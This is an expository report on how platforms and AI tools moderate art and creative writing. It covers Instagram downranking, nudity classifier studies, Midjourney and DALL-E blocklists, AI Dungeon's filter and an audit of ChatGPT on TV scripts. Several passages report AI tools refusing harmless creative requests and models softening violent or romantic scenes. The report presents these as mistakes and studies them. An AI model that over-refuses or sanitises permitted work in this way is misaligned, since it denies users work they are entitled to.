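Suppose a photographer's posts usually reach 4,000 people, half of whom don't follow her, and one viewer in a thousand buys a print. She sells four prints per post on average. If Instagram stops showing her work to people who don't follow her, the average drops to two. But if sales are independent, she would sell two prints or fewer on about 24% of her posts even without downranking, so weak sales from one post wouldn't be enough to show that Instagram had downranked her. The drop in views would be easier to spot, but she would still have to show that Instagram had caused it.

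Sometimes people other than the artist discover that an account has been hidden from search. *Your Post Has Been Deleted*, in Conscientious Photography Magazine, describes its writer's search on Instagram for a young woman whose photographs he followed. Instagram returned "No accounts found", but he then found her in the list of accounts he followed. Her followers could still see her, but a curator who searched for her name would have concluded that she wasn't on Instagram.

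In *Dialing it Back*, Kojah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how creators cope with this uncertainty. They interviewed eight people from marginalised groups, seven of whom also kept diaries for four weeks. One participant tested for downranking by adding their own hashtag to their posts and searching for it. If their most popular posts appeared at the bottom of the results, they suspected downranking and stopped posting for two to four days, which they believed shortened the penalty. The test is weak because nobody outside Instagram knows how it normally orders those results. The study also included only people who believed platforms had downranked them, so it can't establish how common downranking is.

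It does show how suspicion alone changes artists' work. One pole dancer sometimes wore leggings for TikTok, although they made it harder to move. A man held back photographs from a new fetish shoot, though he thought they were excellent, because he didn't know what Instagram counted as "sexual activity".

Kojah and colleagues acknowledge that it can be useful for platforms not to tell people who spread harmful material that it is being restricted, since they might open another account. That is a weak reason not to tell a painter, and in December 2022 Instagram announced that it would start telling users. Its Account Status page now shows whether Instagram has made a person's posts or profile ineligible for recommendation to non-followers, and lets the person appeal.

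Artists on Instagram face two sets of rules. The Community Standards govern what may stay on the platform, and the Recommendation Guidelines govern what Instagram will show to people who don't already follow the artist. The exception for paintings and sculptures lets a nude painting stay up, but Instagram may still not recommend it. Instagram showed the Recommendation Guidelines to a gallery that was promoting a New York exhibition about the nude body, according to Hyperallergic's *Instagram Censors NYC Art Show About the Nude Body*. Downranking of this kind can be a refusal by rule even when the work is allowed on the platform. It hurts unknown artists most, because they depend on new people finding their work.

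Are (2026), in *'Sexy jail’ and performative transparency*, asked 100 people who post pole dancing whether Account Status had helped. Instagram had apologised to pole dancers in 2019 for hiding posts under their most popular hashtags. LSE's *Instagram’s Account Status tools criticised as opaque, ineffective and discriminatory by creators* (2026) reports that 65% said the notifications had not improved their experience, and 72% said the same of the right to appeal. The 72% is a share of respondents, not of appeals rejected. Some respondents said appeals brought no lasting benefit because the software flagged the same posts again, and others never learned the outcome. Some paid for the Meta Verified subscription hoping for better support and received generic replies.

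European law may eventually do more for artists. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users about restrictions on their posts. Kojah and colleagues cite the legal scholar Leerssen, who interprets this requirement as a general ban on secret downranking, with few exceptions. Artists in the EU may therefore have a right to an explanation that artists in the United States lack, even on the same app.

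### Testing classifiers on censored art

Outsiders can't test Meta's own software, so *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) tested three similar, publicly available classifiers. The study used 143 images by almost 80 contemporary artists, obtained from Don't Delete Art. Social platforms or other online services, most often Instagram, had removed all of these images between 2016 and 2023. The study added 3,173 nudes from the online art collection WikiArt and 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit. It also tested CLIP, a model that compares pictures with words, which sorted each image by the phrases it most resembled, such as "Fine Art Nudity" or "Porn".

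| Classifier | Censored art flagged | WikiArt nudes flagged | Pornography flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |
| CLIP with ten phrases | 15.3% | 2.1% | 82.8% |

Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble, wrongly flags less art than the other two conventional classifiers, but that is because it flags less nudity in general. It misses more than a quarter of the pornography. CLIP does better on art than NudeNet but worse on pornography. Of 1,000 pornographic images, CLIP would let through 172 and NudeNet 42, so anyone choosing between them has to weigh those 130 extra images against the additional art that NudeNet would wrongly flag.

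The classifiers NudeNet and Private Detector also wrongly flagged female nudes significantly more often than male ones. OpenNSFW2 flagged half of the female nudes painted before 1800. All three classifiers flagged 11 of 53 paintings by Zinaida Serebriakova, but only 3 of 54 by Amedeo Modigliani, whose stylised figures may look less like photographs.

The researchers then retrained the three classifiers on WikiArt nudes and Reddit pornography, which made them more than 95% accurate on new images from those two sources. But all three passed only about 60% of the censored contemporary art, and Private Detector had passed 78.5% before retraining. This is likely because the classifiers had learned to recognise the kind of nude that hangs in a museum. If so, a platform that trains its software on historical art could protect old paintings but remove the work of living photographers.

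These figures can't be read directly as rates of mistaken refusal, because Riccio and colleagues counted all artistic nudity as safe, whereas Meta bars most nude photographs. Of the censored images, 67% were photographs or photorealistic drawings, so Instagram may have removed many of them by applying its rule correctly. Even a classifier that applied Meta's rules perfectly would remove much of this art.

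All three conventional classifiers passed 55 of the 143 images, even though a platform had removed each of them. These included works by Spirit and by Alphachanneling, the erotic artist who lost posts every month or so. All three flagged only five images, one of them by Coombs. The researchers suggest that classifiers may have improved over the years, or that the platforms use stricter models or apply their own policies. User complaints could also explain some of the removals. Better software would help in some of these cases, but it can't detect all the relevant context. When Instagram apologised in August 2021 for removing the poster of a Pedro Almodóvar film, it cited the "clear artistic context" (The Art Newspaper, 2022), much of which came from Almodóvar's name.

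### Vienna's museums move to OnlyFans

In October 2021 Vienna's tourist board opened an OnlyFans account for nudes from the city's museums, several of which had had trouble with social platforms. That July TikTok had suspended the Albertina's account over photographs by Nobuyoshi Araki, and Facebook had earlier removed an image of the Venus of Willendorf, which belongs to the city's natural history museum. On OnlyFans the museums could show such works uncensored. Early subscribers received a tourist pass or a ticket to see one of the works in person.

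It was a clever publicity stunt, and newspapers around the world covered it. A living artist who did the same would get no such coverage. Are and Briggs explain that OnlyFans has few tools for finding new people to follow, so its creators depend on Instagram and TikTok to bring in subscribers. But a link to OnlyFans can itself attract moderators' attention. Instagram bans offering sexual services, and it may treat even "link in bio" as an offer if the account also has suggestive pictures. An artist who moved her nudes to OnlyFans to save her Instagram account could therefore still lose the account for telling followers where to find them.

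The museums also had much less at stake than individual artists. An OnlyFans account would not lead anyone to mistake the Albertina for a sex worker, and the museum's income does not depend on the site. A young photographer might reasonably worry about what a gallery or landlord would think of such an account. OnlyFans was not a secure alternative either. In August 2021 it announced that it would ban sexually explicit material, then dropped the plan within a week.

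### Meta's treatment of art in 2026

Meta's rules on nudity have changed little since 2019. *Oversight Board Public Comments* (2026), which the National Coalition Against Censorship, a US free-speech group, submitted with Don't Delete Art, lists much the same exceptions as before, and Meta still treats male and "female-presenting" nipples differently. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions, criticised that distinction in January 2023, when it overturned the removal of posts showing transgender and non-binary people bare-chested and called for clearer rules that respected human rights. Three years later, artists still had to work around the distinction.

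The coalition says that Meta had mistakenly disabled half of the accounts that artists reported to the coalition, and that the artists' own appeals had failed. It admits that it knows only of the cases people report. Artists whose appeals succeeded had no reason to ask for help, so the failed appeals are unsurprising. Even so, the comment shows that some artists needed an organisation with contacts at Meta to correct a plain mistake, and most artists don't have access to one.

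On December 8, 2025, Meta permanently terminated the account of Emma Shapiro, who has spent years documenting other artists' removals, one day after she appealed against a suspension, according to The Art Newspaper (2026). She is taking legal action with the help of Avant-Garde Lawyers, who specialise in defending artists. Her project *Exposure Therapy* challenges the treatment of women's nipples as pornographic, and Instagram had removed a picture of hers under its nudity rule in 2021, so some of her posts may well have broken the rules as written. If so, the termination was harsh but not a mistake, though a day is very little time to review an account built over years.

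The Oversight Board took up permanent bans in 2026, but the case didn't help artists. Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes a widely followed Instagram account that had posted threats against a journalist and homophobic slurs. In the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), published on June 4, the Board upheld Meta's decision on a post under the nudity rule, among others, but raised concerns about due process in how Meta disables accounts. Those concerns apply equally to painters, but the nudity ruling doesn't because the post was not art and came from an account with a record of abuse.

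Suspensions continued through the autumn. *Meta restores LGBTQ+ Instagram accounts after unexplained suspensions* (Wells, 2026) reports that in September Meta restored the accounts of LGBTQ+ venues, publications and community figures after suspending them without explanation. In late November, Assigned Media's *Meta has a Censorship Problem* cited the advocacy group Repro Uncensored's count of more than fifty LGBTQ+ accounts suspended in a week, apparently without having broken any rule. Few of these accounts seem to have belonged to artists, but queer artists rely on such venues and publications to find their audience.

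Pressure from the courts may make Meta even more cautious. In 2026, juries and judges in California and New Mexico ruled against large platforms over harm to young users. Shapiro (2026), in *Meta and YouTube’s recent losses in youth social media addiction cases*, argues that the companies may respond by restricting artists and activists. This is plausible because removing a nude is cheaper than redesigning an addictive app. But the children in those cases were harmed too, and a platform could protect minors by hiding nudes from them while still showing them to adults.

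### Artists who left for other reasons

In November 2026 many artists were leaving Instagram and Facebook because of AI, not moderation. CNN interviewed more than a dozen of them for *Artists are quitting Instagram and Facebook over fears AI will steal their work* (2026), and they objected to AI copies of their work and to Meta's proposed changes to its terms of service. The new terms would have let Meta use artists' pictures to train AI, according to InternetUA's *Художники йдуть із Facebook та Instagram через використання їхніх робіт* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the CNN story. Meta postponed the new terms from October 30 to November 20, and then indefinitely.

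These artists will lose some of the same things as people whose accounts Meta deletes, including customers. But they chose to leave, so their departures shouldn't count as losses caused by refusals. Some of them wanted Meta to remove more. Matty Burnham, a British watercolour painter, found fake profiles on Facebook and Instagram selling AI versions of his paintings. Another artist, Andrew Scott, complained about an account that had turned his work into AI videos, one of which had more than 50 million views. The account kept making them after he complained.

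## Content filters inside AI writing and image tools, 2021 to 2025

Companies that run AI writing and image tools also moderate what people make with them, but they act before a finished work exists. After Facebook removed the photograph of Kim Phuc, a newspaper and a prime minister could repost it in protest. A user whose prompt is refused by an image generator has no picture to post, only the prompt and an error message, which usually nobody else sees.

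One such refusal harms the user far less than a deleted Instagram account does, and often wastes no more than a minute or two. But it comes when the idea is new and easy to drop, and the user can't show that the picture would have been harmless, because nobody has seen it. The companies also have more reason to be cautious than a social network does, since their own software would have made the picture.

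### AI Dungeon's filter

In December 2019 the Utah startup Latitude launched *AI Dungeon*, a text game in which a player types what a character does and an AI model writes what happens next. According to Utah Business, the game had over a million players within six weeks. *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (Simonite, 2021) reports that in the summer of 2020 OpenAI gave Latitude early access to a more powerful commercial model.

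In early 2021 Latitude, the maker of AI Dungeon, learned that players were publishing stories that depicted the sexual exploitation of children. OpenAI, then its only supplier of language models, banned such stories, and Latitude agreed with the ban. AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* explains that Latitude had to choose quickly between building its own filter and adopting OpenAI's, which would also have blocked sex and fantasy violence. Latitude feared a shutdown, so it rushed out its own filter that April.

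TechSpot reported that the filter blocked the sentence "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop". The filter seems to have taken "8-year-old" for a child's age without checking what was eight years old. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes how it flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle just after the player typed "fuck". In another of that player's stories, about a mother, the AI couldn't mention her children, even when she hugged them goodbye before work. Players also posted screenshots of passages that the filter should have caught but didn't. Since it erred in both directions, changing the threshold alone would not have fixed it.

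Latitude's staff also read flagged stories, which players had believed to be private. If a flag looked correct, staff might read the player's other stories too. A security researcher who had found a way to see everything players typed estimated that about a third of the stories were sexually explicit. One player had used the game to deal with experiences of child sexual assault, because it let the player pause or edit a scene at any point. This player compared the new moderation to learning there had been "a hidden camera in the bedroom all along".

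Latitude had to do something about the stories that started the dispute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a statement to Wired that nobody wanted this kind of future for AI. But the first version of the filter also banned players automatically, and Latitude later admitted that some of those bans were wrong. Some players lost their accounts over text they had not written. Both the data Latitude had used to adapt the model and OpenAI's underlying model contained unsafe material, so the AI sometimes added it to stories by itself. When a person and a model take turns writing a story, a moderator can't assume that the person chose everything in it, as an Instagram moderator usually can with a posted picture.

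These refusals were private, but they led to a public protest because many players hit the same filter in the same week and could compare screenshots on a forum. The game's rating in Google's app store fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6. Latitude ended human review of players' stories in August 2021. It later apologised and changed its main AI supplier.

### Lists of blocked words

Early image generators relied on lists of blocked words and refused any prompt that contained one. This method was fast and took little computing power, but it ignored what the word meant in its sentence.

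*Dall-E 2 false positives for content violations*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, collects complaints about the image generator. One user had asked for a sunny street in rural Japan, with cherry blossoms and young women in the heavily tanned *ganguro* style. The tool refused and displayed a warning that further violations could lead to automatic suspension. Another user found that it rejected a sentence about the Netherlands and its dikes, presumably because "dike" can also be a slur.

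The list of blocked words at Midjourney, a rival company, was especially restrictive for people making work about women's bodies. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023) names "placenta", "fallopian tubes", "cervix" and "sperm". The word ban was meant to be temporary, but Midjourney sometimes locked users out for a while for trying the words. In The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023), a reporter describes asking both companies' tools for abortion pills in the style of Matisse, and both refused. Midjourney also refused Julia Rockwell, a data analyst who wanted a picture of a placenta as a present for a friend who studies them. It allowed "liver" and "kidney", and it would draw a stethoscope but not a speculum.

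Midjourney's rules barred nudity and sexual organs, which may explain why it refused to draw a vulva. None of the rules that The Intercept quotes would obviously bar a placenta or a pill, so those refusals look like mistakes.

The list had a purpose, because prompts about gynaecology that got past it produced some horrific pictures, including one of a naked woman screaming on an examination table with a slash on her throat. Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told The Intercept that companies could remove or balance the sexualised images in their training data, but that this was slow and expensive. They blocked words instead, which he said produced "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives". The filter that refused Rockwell's request for an image of a placenta was there to compensate for a fault in the model.

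Some blocked words were politicians' names rather than sexual or gory terms. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2023) reports that Midjourney would draw Joe Biden surrounded by Disney characters but refused the same picture of Xi. Midjourney's head, David Holz, argued that Chinese political satire by "random people" on the service added very little and that "the cost-benefit-analysis seems clear". The company had made a rule against these images, and few satirists would agree that the satire added so little. PBS's *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms* (2024) reports that the company also began blocking pictures of both American presidential candidates in March 2024. That block was easier to justify because a realistic fake could mislead voters, but blocking names also stops caricatures.

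In 2023, Midjourney announced that it would replace its list of blocked words. The Decoder's *Midjourney now has an easy mode and a new AI moderation system* gives the example of "arrest", which the company had blocked after fake photographs of Donald Trump's arrest spread online, although the word has plenty of innocent uses. In the new system, a quick AI check reads each prompt in context, and a user who objects to a refusal can send the prompt to a more powerful model. Midjourney called this second check "quite expensive" and allowed each user 25 unsuccessful objections a day. It hoped that almost 100% of innocent prompts would get through. Boucher, a Midjourney user with a personal blog, complained that the second AI ignored appeals and that the button for notifying the developers only returned a message that his prompt had expired.

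### DALL-E 3 and its chain of filters

OpenAI kept its blocklists and added other filters. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes four ways its next image generator, which people used through ChatGPT, could refuse a request. ChatGPT could decline to write the prompt, a classifier could flag the user's message, a blocklist could match a word, and another classifier could block the finished picture. Even if each filter wrongly stopped only 2% of harmless requests, the four together would stop nearly 8%, assuming their mistakes were independent.

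OpenAI published error rates for a classifier that detects "racy" images. In one internal test, an early version caught 88.9% of the racy images and wrongly flagged 22.3% of the others. After OpenAI tuned the classifier and cleaned its training data, it wrongly flagged only 10.4% and still caught 88.1% of the racy images.

Even at the improved rates, most flagged pictures could be innocent if users rarely make racy ones. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 pictures are racy. The classifier would catch about 18 of them and wrongly flag about 102 of the other 980. Error rates in actual use may well be lower, since companies often fill such tests with borderline cases.

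When a classifier flagged a finished picture, OpenAI could run the prompt again and steer the model away from the flagged content instead of refusing. ChatGPT also rewrote users' prompts, removing the names of public figures and making branded objects generic. OpenAI acknowledged that automatic rewriting could change a prompt's meaning. Artists still received a picture but may not have known what ChatGPT had removed.

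Filtering training data can also limit what a tool produces. OpenAI found that removing sexual images from its training data also removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. It later relaxed the broadest of these filters for DALL-E 3, partly to avoid underrepresenting women.

### What the tools' policies offered users

In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied both the written rules behind such filters and people's experience of them. To study the rules, they collected 51 web pages of terms, policies and help in September and December 2024, covering 14 online tools from US companies, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Midjourney and Adobe's Firefly.

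Most of the companies kept the power to refuse requests but left users responsible for the results. All 14 forbade users to bypass the restrictions. Twelve made users liable for their prompts, the tool's output and their use of that output, and 13 disclaimed responsibility for the output. This arrangement is uncomfortable after the AI Dungeon bans, because a user could be liable for a passage that the model introduced.

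Only five tools clearly described an appeal outside the courts, mostly against account penalties, so users usually had no way to appeal a blocked picture. Three tools mentioned a way to give feedback on a questionable refusal. DreamStudio, an image generator, advised users unhappy with a blurred picture to try a different prompt.

Many of the rules applied to all "content" and did not separate creative writing from ordinary conversation. Under such a rule, a villain's threat in a play counts the same as a threat to a neighbour unless a person or a model considers the context.

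### What Reddit users reported

For the second part of the study, Gao and colleagues searched seven Reddit forums about six tools: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot's image generator, Gemini, Midjourney and Perplexity. Searches for words such as "censor", "ban" and "filter" returned 5,185 posts, of which the researchers kept 1,123 about moderation of creative work. They randomly selected 130 of these, with their 3,839 comments, and at least two researchers coded each one by theme.

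The filters did much of what the companies built them to do. Users of all six tools described moderation that blocked malicious requests, such as those for pornography, scams and hate speech, or immediately removed the results. Users of three tools were grateful for this. One, commenting on a blocked request for pornography, was glad that such fakes had not existed when they were a teenager and that OpenAI was now protecting people from them.

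The same discussions contained many complaints:

| Complaint | Tools, out of six | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tool ignored the creative context | 6 | A Halloween picture refused over the word "blood" |
| It refused harmless requests | 5 | A portrait refused over the word "headshot" |
| It treated similar requests differently | 5 | Batman and Catwoman's wedding refused, Nightwing and Starfire's allowed |
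| It gave a poor explanation or none | 5 | ChatGPT could not explain why one of four fox sketches was blocked |
| The written rules were unclear | 3 | A Midjourney user could not tell whether a bare male chest was acceptable |
| Appeals were slow or useless | 3 | A banned user waited five months to get an account back |

DALL-E plainly made a mistake when it refused a request for a portrait that used the word "headshot." The user assumed that it had blocked the word because it can also mean a shot to the head. Midjourney similarly refused a kitchen scene because of its cutting board. Another user had trouble with a ChatGPT request involving two characters touching foreheads in affection.

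The complaints about context are harder to classify because many of the refusals broadly fitted the written rules. For example, a rule that bars gore in all pictures also covers a gory painting. Users wanted horror, fantasy violence and romance, and argued that the tools were stricter than network television or books for young teenagers.

One user of ChatGPT's image generator described thinking of something to try, fearing an arbitrary warning, "and then just not trying anything", and eventually stopped using the tool. This is only one person's comment, but evidence of ideas never tried is rare. The user who waited five months for an account blamed the ban on innocent mistakes.

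Writers also complained about softened text. One found that whenever anything bad happened to the hero of a fight scene, ChatGPT had him recover at once and become a role model to everyone. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to how companies train models towards widely accepted views. If they are right, removing the filters would not have fixed the scene.

None of this shows how often refusals happen. The table counts the tools that users complained about, so "five of six" is not the share of requests that failed. The evidence for some tools was also very thin. The sample included only one post from Perplexity's forum, with three comments, so a problem that seems absent there may just not have been mentioned. Searching for words like "censor" favours complaints, since people rarely post about requests that a filter allowed. The researchers had only users' descriptions of what they had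 asked for. They also set no starting date for the posts, so some complaints may concern word lists that Midjourney had already replaced. Comparing refusal rates between genres requires an audit, in which researchers send a system many inputs and count the results.

Companies have better figures but rarely publish them. Gao and colleagues cite a CNBC report that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for election-related images before the 2024 US vote. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of those requests were meant to deceive voters and how many were for cartoons.

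### Free and paid versions

A tool's refusals can also depend on how much the user pays. For *ChatGPT doesn’t want to write your Stucky fanfic*, a September 2023 story in The Verge, Robertson asked ChatGPT for fan fiction about romantic couples, using fans' nicknames for them and requesting nothing sexual. The free version, which ran on GPT-3.5, refused to write about "Stucky" (Steve Rogers, who is Captain America, and his friend Bucky Barnes), "Destiel" (a couple from the television series *Supernatural*) and "Hannigram" (Hannibal Lecter and the investigator Will Graham). It did write tame romances about Kirk and Spock and about Rey and Kylo Ren from *Star Wars*.

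When Robertson asked OpenAI about this, a spokesperson suggested trying GPT-4, the model for paying customers. GPT-4 accepted every name that the free version had seemed to reject. The three refused couples are all male, but so are Kirk and Spock, so a simple block on gay romance doesn't explain the pattern. Robertson suspected that the older model associated certain names with explicit stories. OpenAI would not discuss on the record whether the blocks were deliberate.

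This was one reporter's test of two models, and the results probably differed because GPT-4 was a better model, not because OpenAI planned to charge for permission. Fan fiction rarely earns its writers anything, so many of them would have had little reason to pay $20 a month for a subscription. Either way, those who didn't subscribe still faced a mistake that OpenAI's newer model no longer made.

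In *New content filters are crippling creative writting and narrative role-playing*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, subscribers complained of refusals that had begun in late 2025. One reported that ChatGPT had described a character strangling another with his own intestines, "but god forbid kissing!"

People who can choose between several tools are better protected than those who can't. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) describes how Microsoft's Copilot refused to summarise published material on AI in the Gaza war, citing "blocked content", while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok complied. The request was not about art, but a playwright researching that war would have the same difficulty if her employer or university provided only Copilot.

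### What had changed by late 2026

OpenAI began to loosen its approach to moderation in February 2025, when it removed the orange warning boxes that ChatGPT sometimes attached to prompts, according to The Roznama's *OpenAI strips warnings from ChatGPT, but its content policy hasnt changed* (2025). Two employees responsible for the models' behaviour publicly asked users for examples of refusals they found unjustified. OpenAI did not change its rules for users, but that month it also relaxed its instructions to the models on sexual and violent material, calling this a move away from "AI paternalism" (Fortune, 2025). Fewer warnings should help people who had stopped trying ideas for fear of triggering one, though users who are close to breaking a rule now get less notice.

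OpenAI remained cautious about promising appeals. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies, quotes the company as telling users that they "may have the ability to appeal" if it acts against their account.

Midjourney's software blocks some text and images automatically, but a prompt that gets through is not necessarily allowed, according to a June 2026 version of the company's *Community Guidelines*. Under the version that the tracker ConductAtlas captured on September 11, 2026, anyone who attempts to break the rules with Midjourney's image editor faces suspension or a ban without a refund. ConductAtlas found no appeals process in the document, so a subscriber banned by mistake could lose both the account and the money.

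AI Dungeon went furthest in reducing moderation. By March 2026, its guidebook promised that Latitude would never moderate unpublished single-player stories, and that players would not be flagged, suspended or banned for anything they did in them. The remaining limits apply to the AI, which must not produce material that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. If the filter blocks a reply, the player faces no penalty and no employee reads the story. The game generates several replies to each turn, so the player can often receive another one. Players can also choose between three safety levels, roughly equivalent to the film ratings PG, PG-13 and R.

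Under these rules, the players Latitude banned in 2021 for text the model had written would have kept their accounts. The player who used the game to deal with childhood abuse could do so without a stranger reading it, although the filter might still block a reply if it mistook an account of abuse for praise of it. The tradeoff is that Latitude will not act on what players themselves type in private, including the kind of stories that led to the filter.

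## Which genres are flagged most, from the 2024 television audit onward

An audit can show which genres meet the most refusals, unlike the Reddit complaints that Gao and colleagues collected. Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) ran one on television scripts in *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*. During the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike they had wondered whether ChatGPT could write a good script, but it refused so often that they studied its moderation instead.

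### A hundred shows and one classifier

The researchers took the first season of 100 shows popular in the United States, a total of 1,392 episodes. They collected 3,309 synopses, up to three per episode: one or two sentences from the film site IMDb, a longer summary from Wikipedia and, for 528 episodes, a detailed account of the plot. They replaced most characters' names with labels such as "Character A" to make the models less likely to recognise the show. Then they asked GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4 for a long script with substantial dialogue. They also found 81 real scripts online, most of them for pilot episodes.

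The 2024 television audit ran every script through OpenAI's moderation classifier, which then had eleven categories. The classifier sometimes scored the same text differently, so the audit ran each generated script 20 times and each real script 60 times.

| Scripts | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 6,618 | 18.6% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 3,309 | 17.2% |
| Real | 81 | 69.1% |

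Although OpenAI allowed 13-year-olds to use ChatGPT, the classifier flagged half of the real scripts rated TV-PG, a label for shows that may be unsuitable for younger children, and 71% of those rated TV-14.

The classifier flagged scripts mainly for violence. It flagged more than 45% of the GPT-3.5 scripts for each of five shows: *Luke Cage*, *Daredevil*, *Gotham*, *Game of Thrones* and *Arrow*. All but *Game of Thrones* are superhero shows with many fights. OpenAI's definition of violence made no exception for fiction, so most of these flags were probably accurate.

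The researchers also estimated the threshold for a flag in each category, which had to lie between the highest score that had not produced a flag and the lowest that had. The thresholds were about 0.62 for violence, 0.53 for sexual content, 0.42 for harassment and only about 0.01 for instructions on self-harm. Dividing a script's score by the threshold shows how close it came to a flag, with 1 meaning it reached the threshold. The GPT-3.5 scripts for *Luke Cage* averaged 0.93 on this measure for violence, so if OpenAI had lowered the threshold from 0.62 to 0.57, a script with the average score would have been flagged.

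### How the genres compared

Most shows have several genre labels, so Mahomed and colleagues ran a linear regression on the GPT-3.5 results. It estimates how much each label changes the chance of a flag when the age rating and the other labels stay the same.

| Genre label | Change in the chance of a flag, in percentage points | Shows with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Drama | +25.7 | 86 |
| Animation | +24.8 | 3 |
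| Science fiction | +23.0 | 27 |
| Horror | +22.3 | 11 |
| Crime | +17.4 | 36 |
| Fantasy | +11.9 | 17 |
| Thriller | +9.0 | 48 |
| Comedy | +3.1 (could be chance) | 25 |
| Romance | −0.1 (could be chance) | 19 |
| Mystery | −8.3 | 39 |

By these estimates, a crime drama is 43 points more likely to be flagged than a similar episode labeled neither crime nor mystery. If it is also a mystery, the difference falls to 35 points. The negative figure for mystery therefore means only that detective stories are flagged less often than other crime stories. Each step up in age rating adds 4.4 points.

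Some of these estimates rest on very few shows. Only 14 of the 100 shows were not dramas, so the figure for drama depends heavily on those 14. The animated shows included *The Simpsons*, *South Park* and *Rick and Morty*, and their flags came largely from high harassment scores. The animation result therefore applies to rude cartoons for adults, not to animators' work in general. War had the largest estimate, 42 points, but it came from nine episodes of a single show and could be due to chance.

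The regression also treats every episode as separate evidence, although episodes of *South Park* share characters and a style of insult. This makes the estimates for small genres look more certain than they are. The results for crime and science fiction are more reliable because they draw on 36 and 27 shows.

### What happened to a flagged script

The audit counted flags, not refusals. The researchers used OpenAI's developer interface, which returned a script whether or not the classifier flagged it. In informal trials of ChatGPT in late 2023, they found that it left most text alone. It highlighted some text in orange and warned that it might break the rules, but left it readable. In the most serious cases, it hid the text and showed a red warning.

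*Censoring Creativity* (2024), Penn Engineering's article about the audit, quotes Sorelle Friedler, one of the researchers, as saying that 69% of the real scripts "wouldn't make it through the content filters". That is true only if ChatGPT hid everything the classifier flagged, which the researchers did not test on a large scale. The article describes one such case, in which ChatGPT answered a prompt based on *Game of Thrones* with a red warning and no script.

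GPT-4 refused to write scripts much less often than the classifier flagged them. The researchers searched its 3,309 replies for the word "copyright" and the phrases "cannot fulfill" and "can't fulfill". Of the 43 matching replies, 34 contained a script anyway. The other nine made up about 0.3% of all replies, while the classifier flagged 17.2% of GPT-4's scripts. Some objections were unrelated to sex or violence, such as when GPT-4 turned down an episode of *Supernatural* as too long and complex. For *Sex Education*, it first said that it could not write material that "may be considered explicit", then wrote a script called *Undercover High*.

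The search could have missed refusals that were worded differently. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 unexplained refusals by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and found that 72% were identical. Newer models vary their wording more and tend to give reasons, so a search for stock phrases would miss more of their refusals.

### Long scripts and short ones

The gap between 69.1% and 18.6% may partly reflect script length, so it is weak evidence that real television is far more violent than what GPT-3.5 would write. Real scripts averaged 11,728 words, while generated ones averaged only 576 in a trial of the prompt, and a longer script has more room for violent scenes.

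Suppose that every 576-word stretch of a script has an 18.6% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, and that one flagged stretch is enough to flag the whole script. A real script is about 20.4 times as long as a generated one, so its chance of a flag would be

1 − (1 − 0.186)^20.4 ≈ 98%.

Length alone could therefore produce a larger gap than the one in the audit. A full-length script would have a 69.1% chance of being flagged if each stretch had only a 5.6% chance.

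The stretches are not really independent, since a show with one murder tends to have more. The audit gives some idea of how strongly flags depend on the story. GPT-3.5 wrote two scripts from each synopsis, and the classifier flagged both or neither in 88.3% of cases. If flags were independent, the two would have matched only about 70% of the time. If the stretches of a script were always either all flagged or all not flagged, length would make no difference and the rate for real scripts would stay at 18.6%. The actual figure lies between the two extremes, so length could explain the whole gap, but the audit doesn't prove that it does. Scoring the real scripts in pieces of 576 words would have largely settled the question.

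Unequal numbers of runs may have widened the gap further. When comparing paired scripts, the researchers counted a script as flagged if any of its runs produced a flag. If they used the same rule for the headline figures, each real script had 60 chances to be flagged, compared with 20 for each generated script.

### Why romance scored so low

Romance and comedy had the lowest scores among the GPT-3.5 scripts. Mahomed and colleagues found this surprising for romance, which often involves sex. They attribute it to the model avoiding sex in its writing, which left the classifier with nothing to flag. Real scripts did score much higher for sexual content than generated ones. In every genre, the detailed synopses also scored higher than the scripts the models wrote from them.

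Part of that drop may be due to the length limit. A model that has to fit a whole episode into about 600 words must leave things out, and it might cut a sex scene just to save space. The researchers did not check whether the scripts matched their synopses, so they can't say how much the models toned down and how much they only shortened.

If the model did avoid sex, the low score doesn't reflect the scenes the model left out, and the genre with the fewest flags is not necessarily the one the tool serves best. A romance writer whose synopsis has two people going to bed might get a script in which they say goodnight at the door. The classifier would pass it, and the audit would record one more romance without a flag. A crime writer whose stabbing is flagged still has the stabbing in the script, unless ChatGPT hides it.

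### Villains who lose their cunning

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of softening directly in *Too Good to be Bad*, which tested whether models could play 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. They told each model it was an expert actor, gave it a character profile and a scene, and had it continue the story. Another model then looked for places where the performance contradicted the character and rated the severity of each lapse. Scores started at 5, lost points for lapses and gained a little for longer parts.

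On average, the models scored 3.21 for moral paragons such as Jean Valjean, 3.14 for good people with flaws, 2.71 for selfish characters and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was between good people with flaws and selfish characters.

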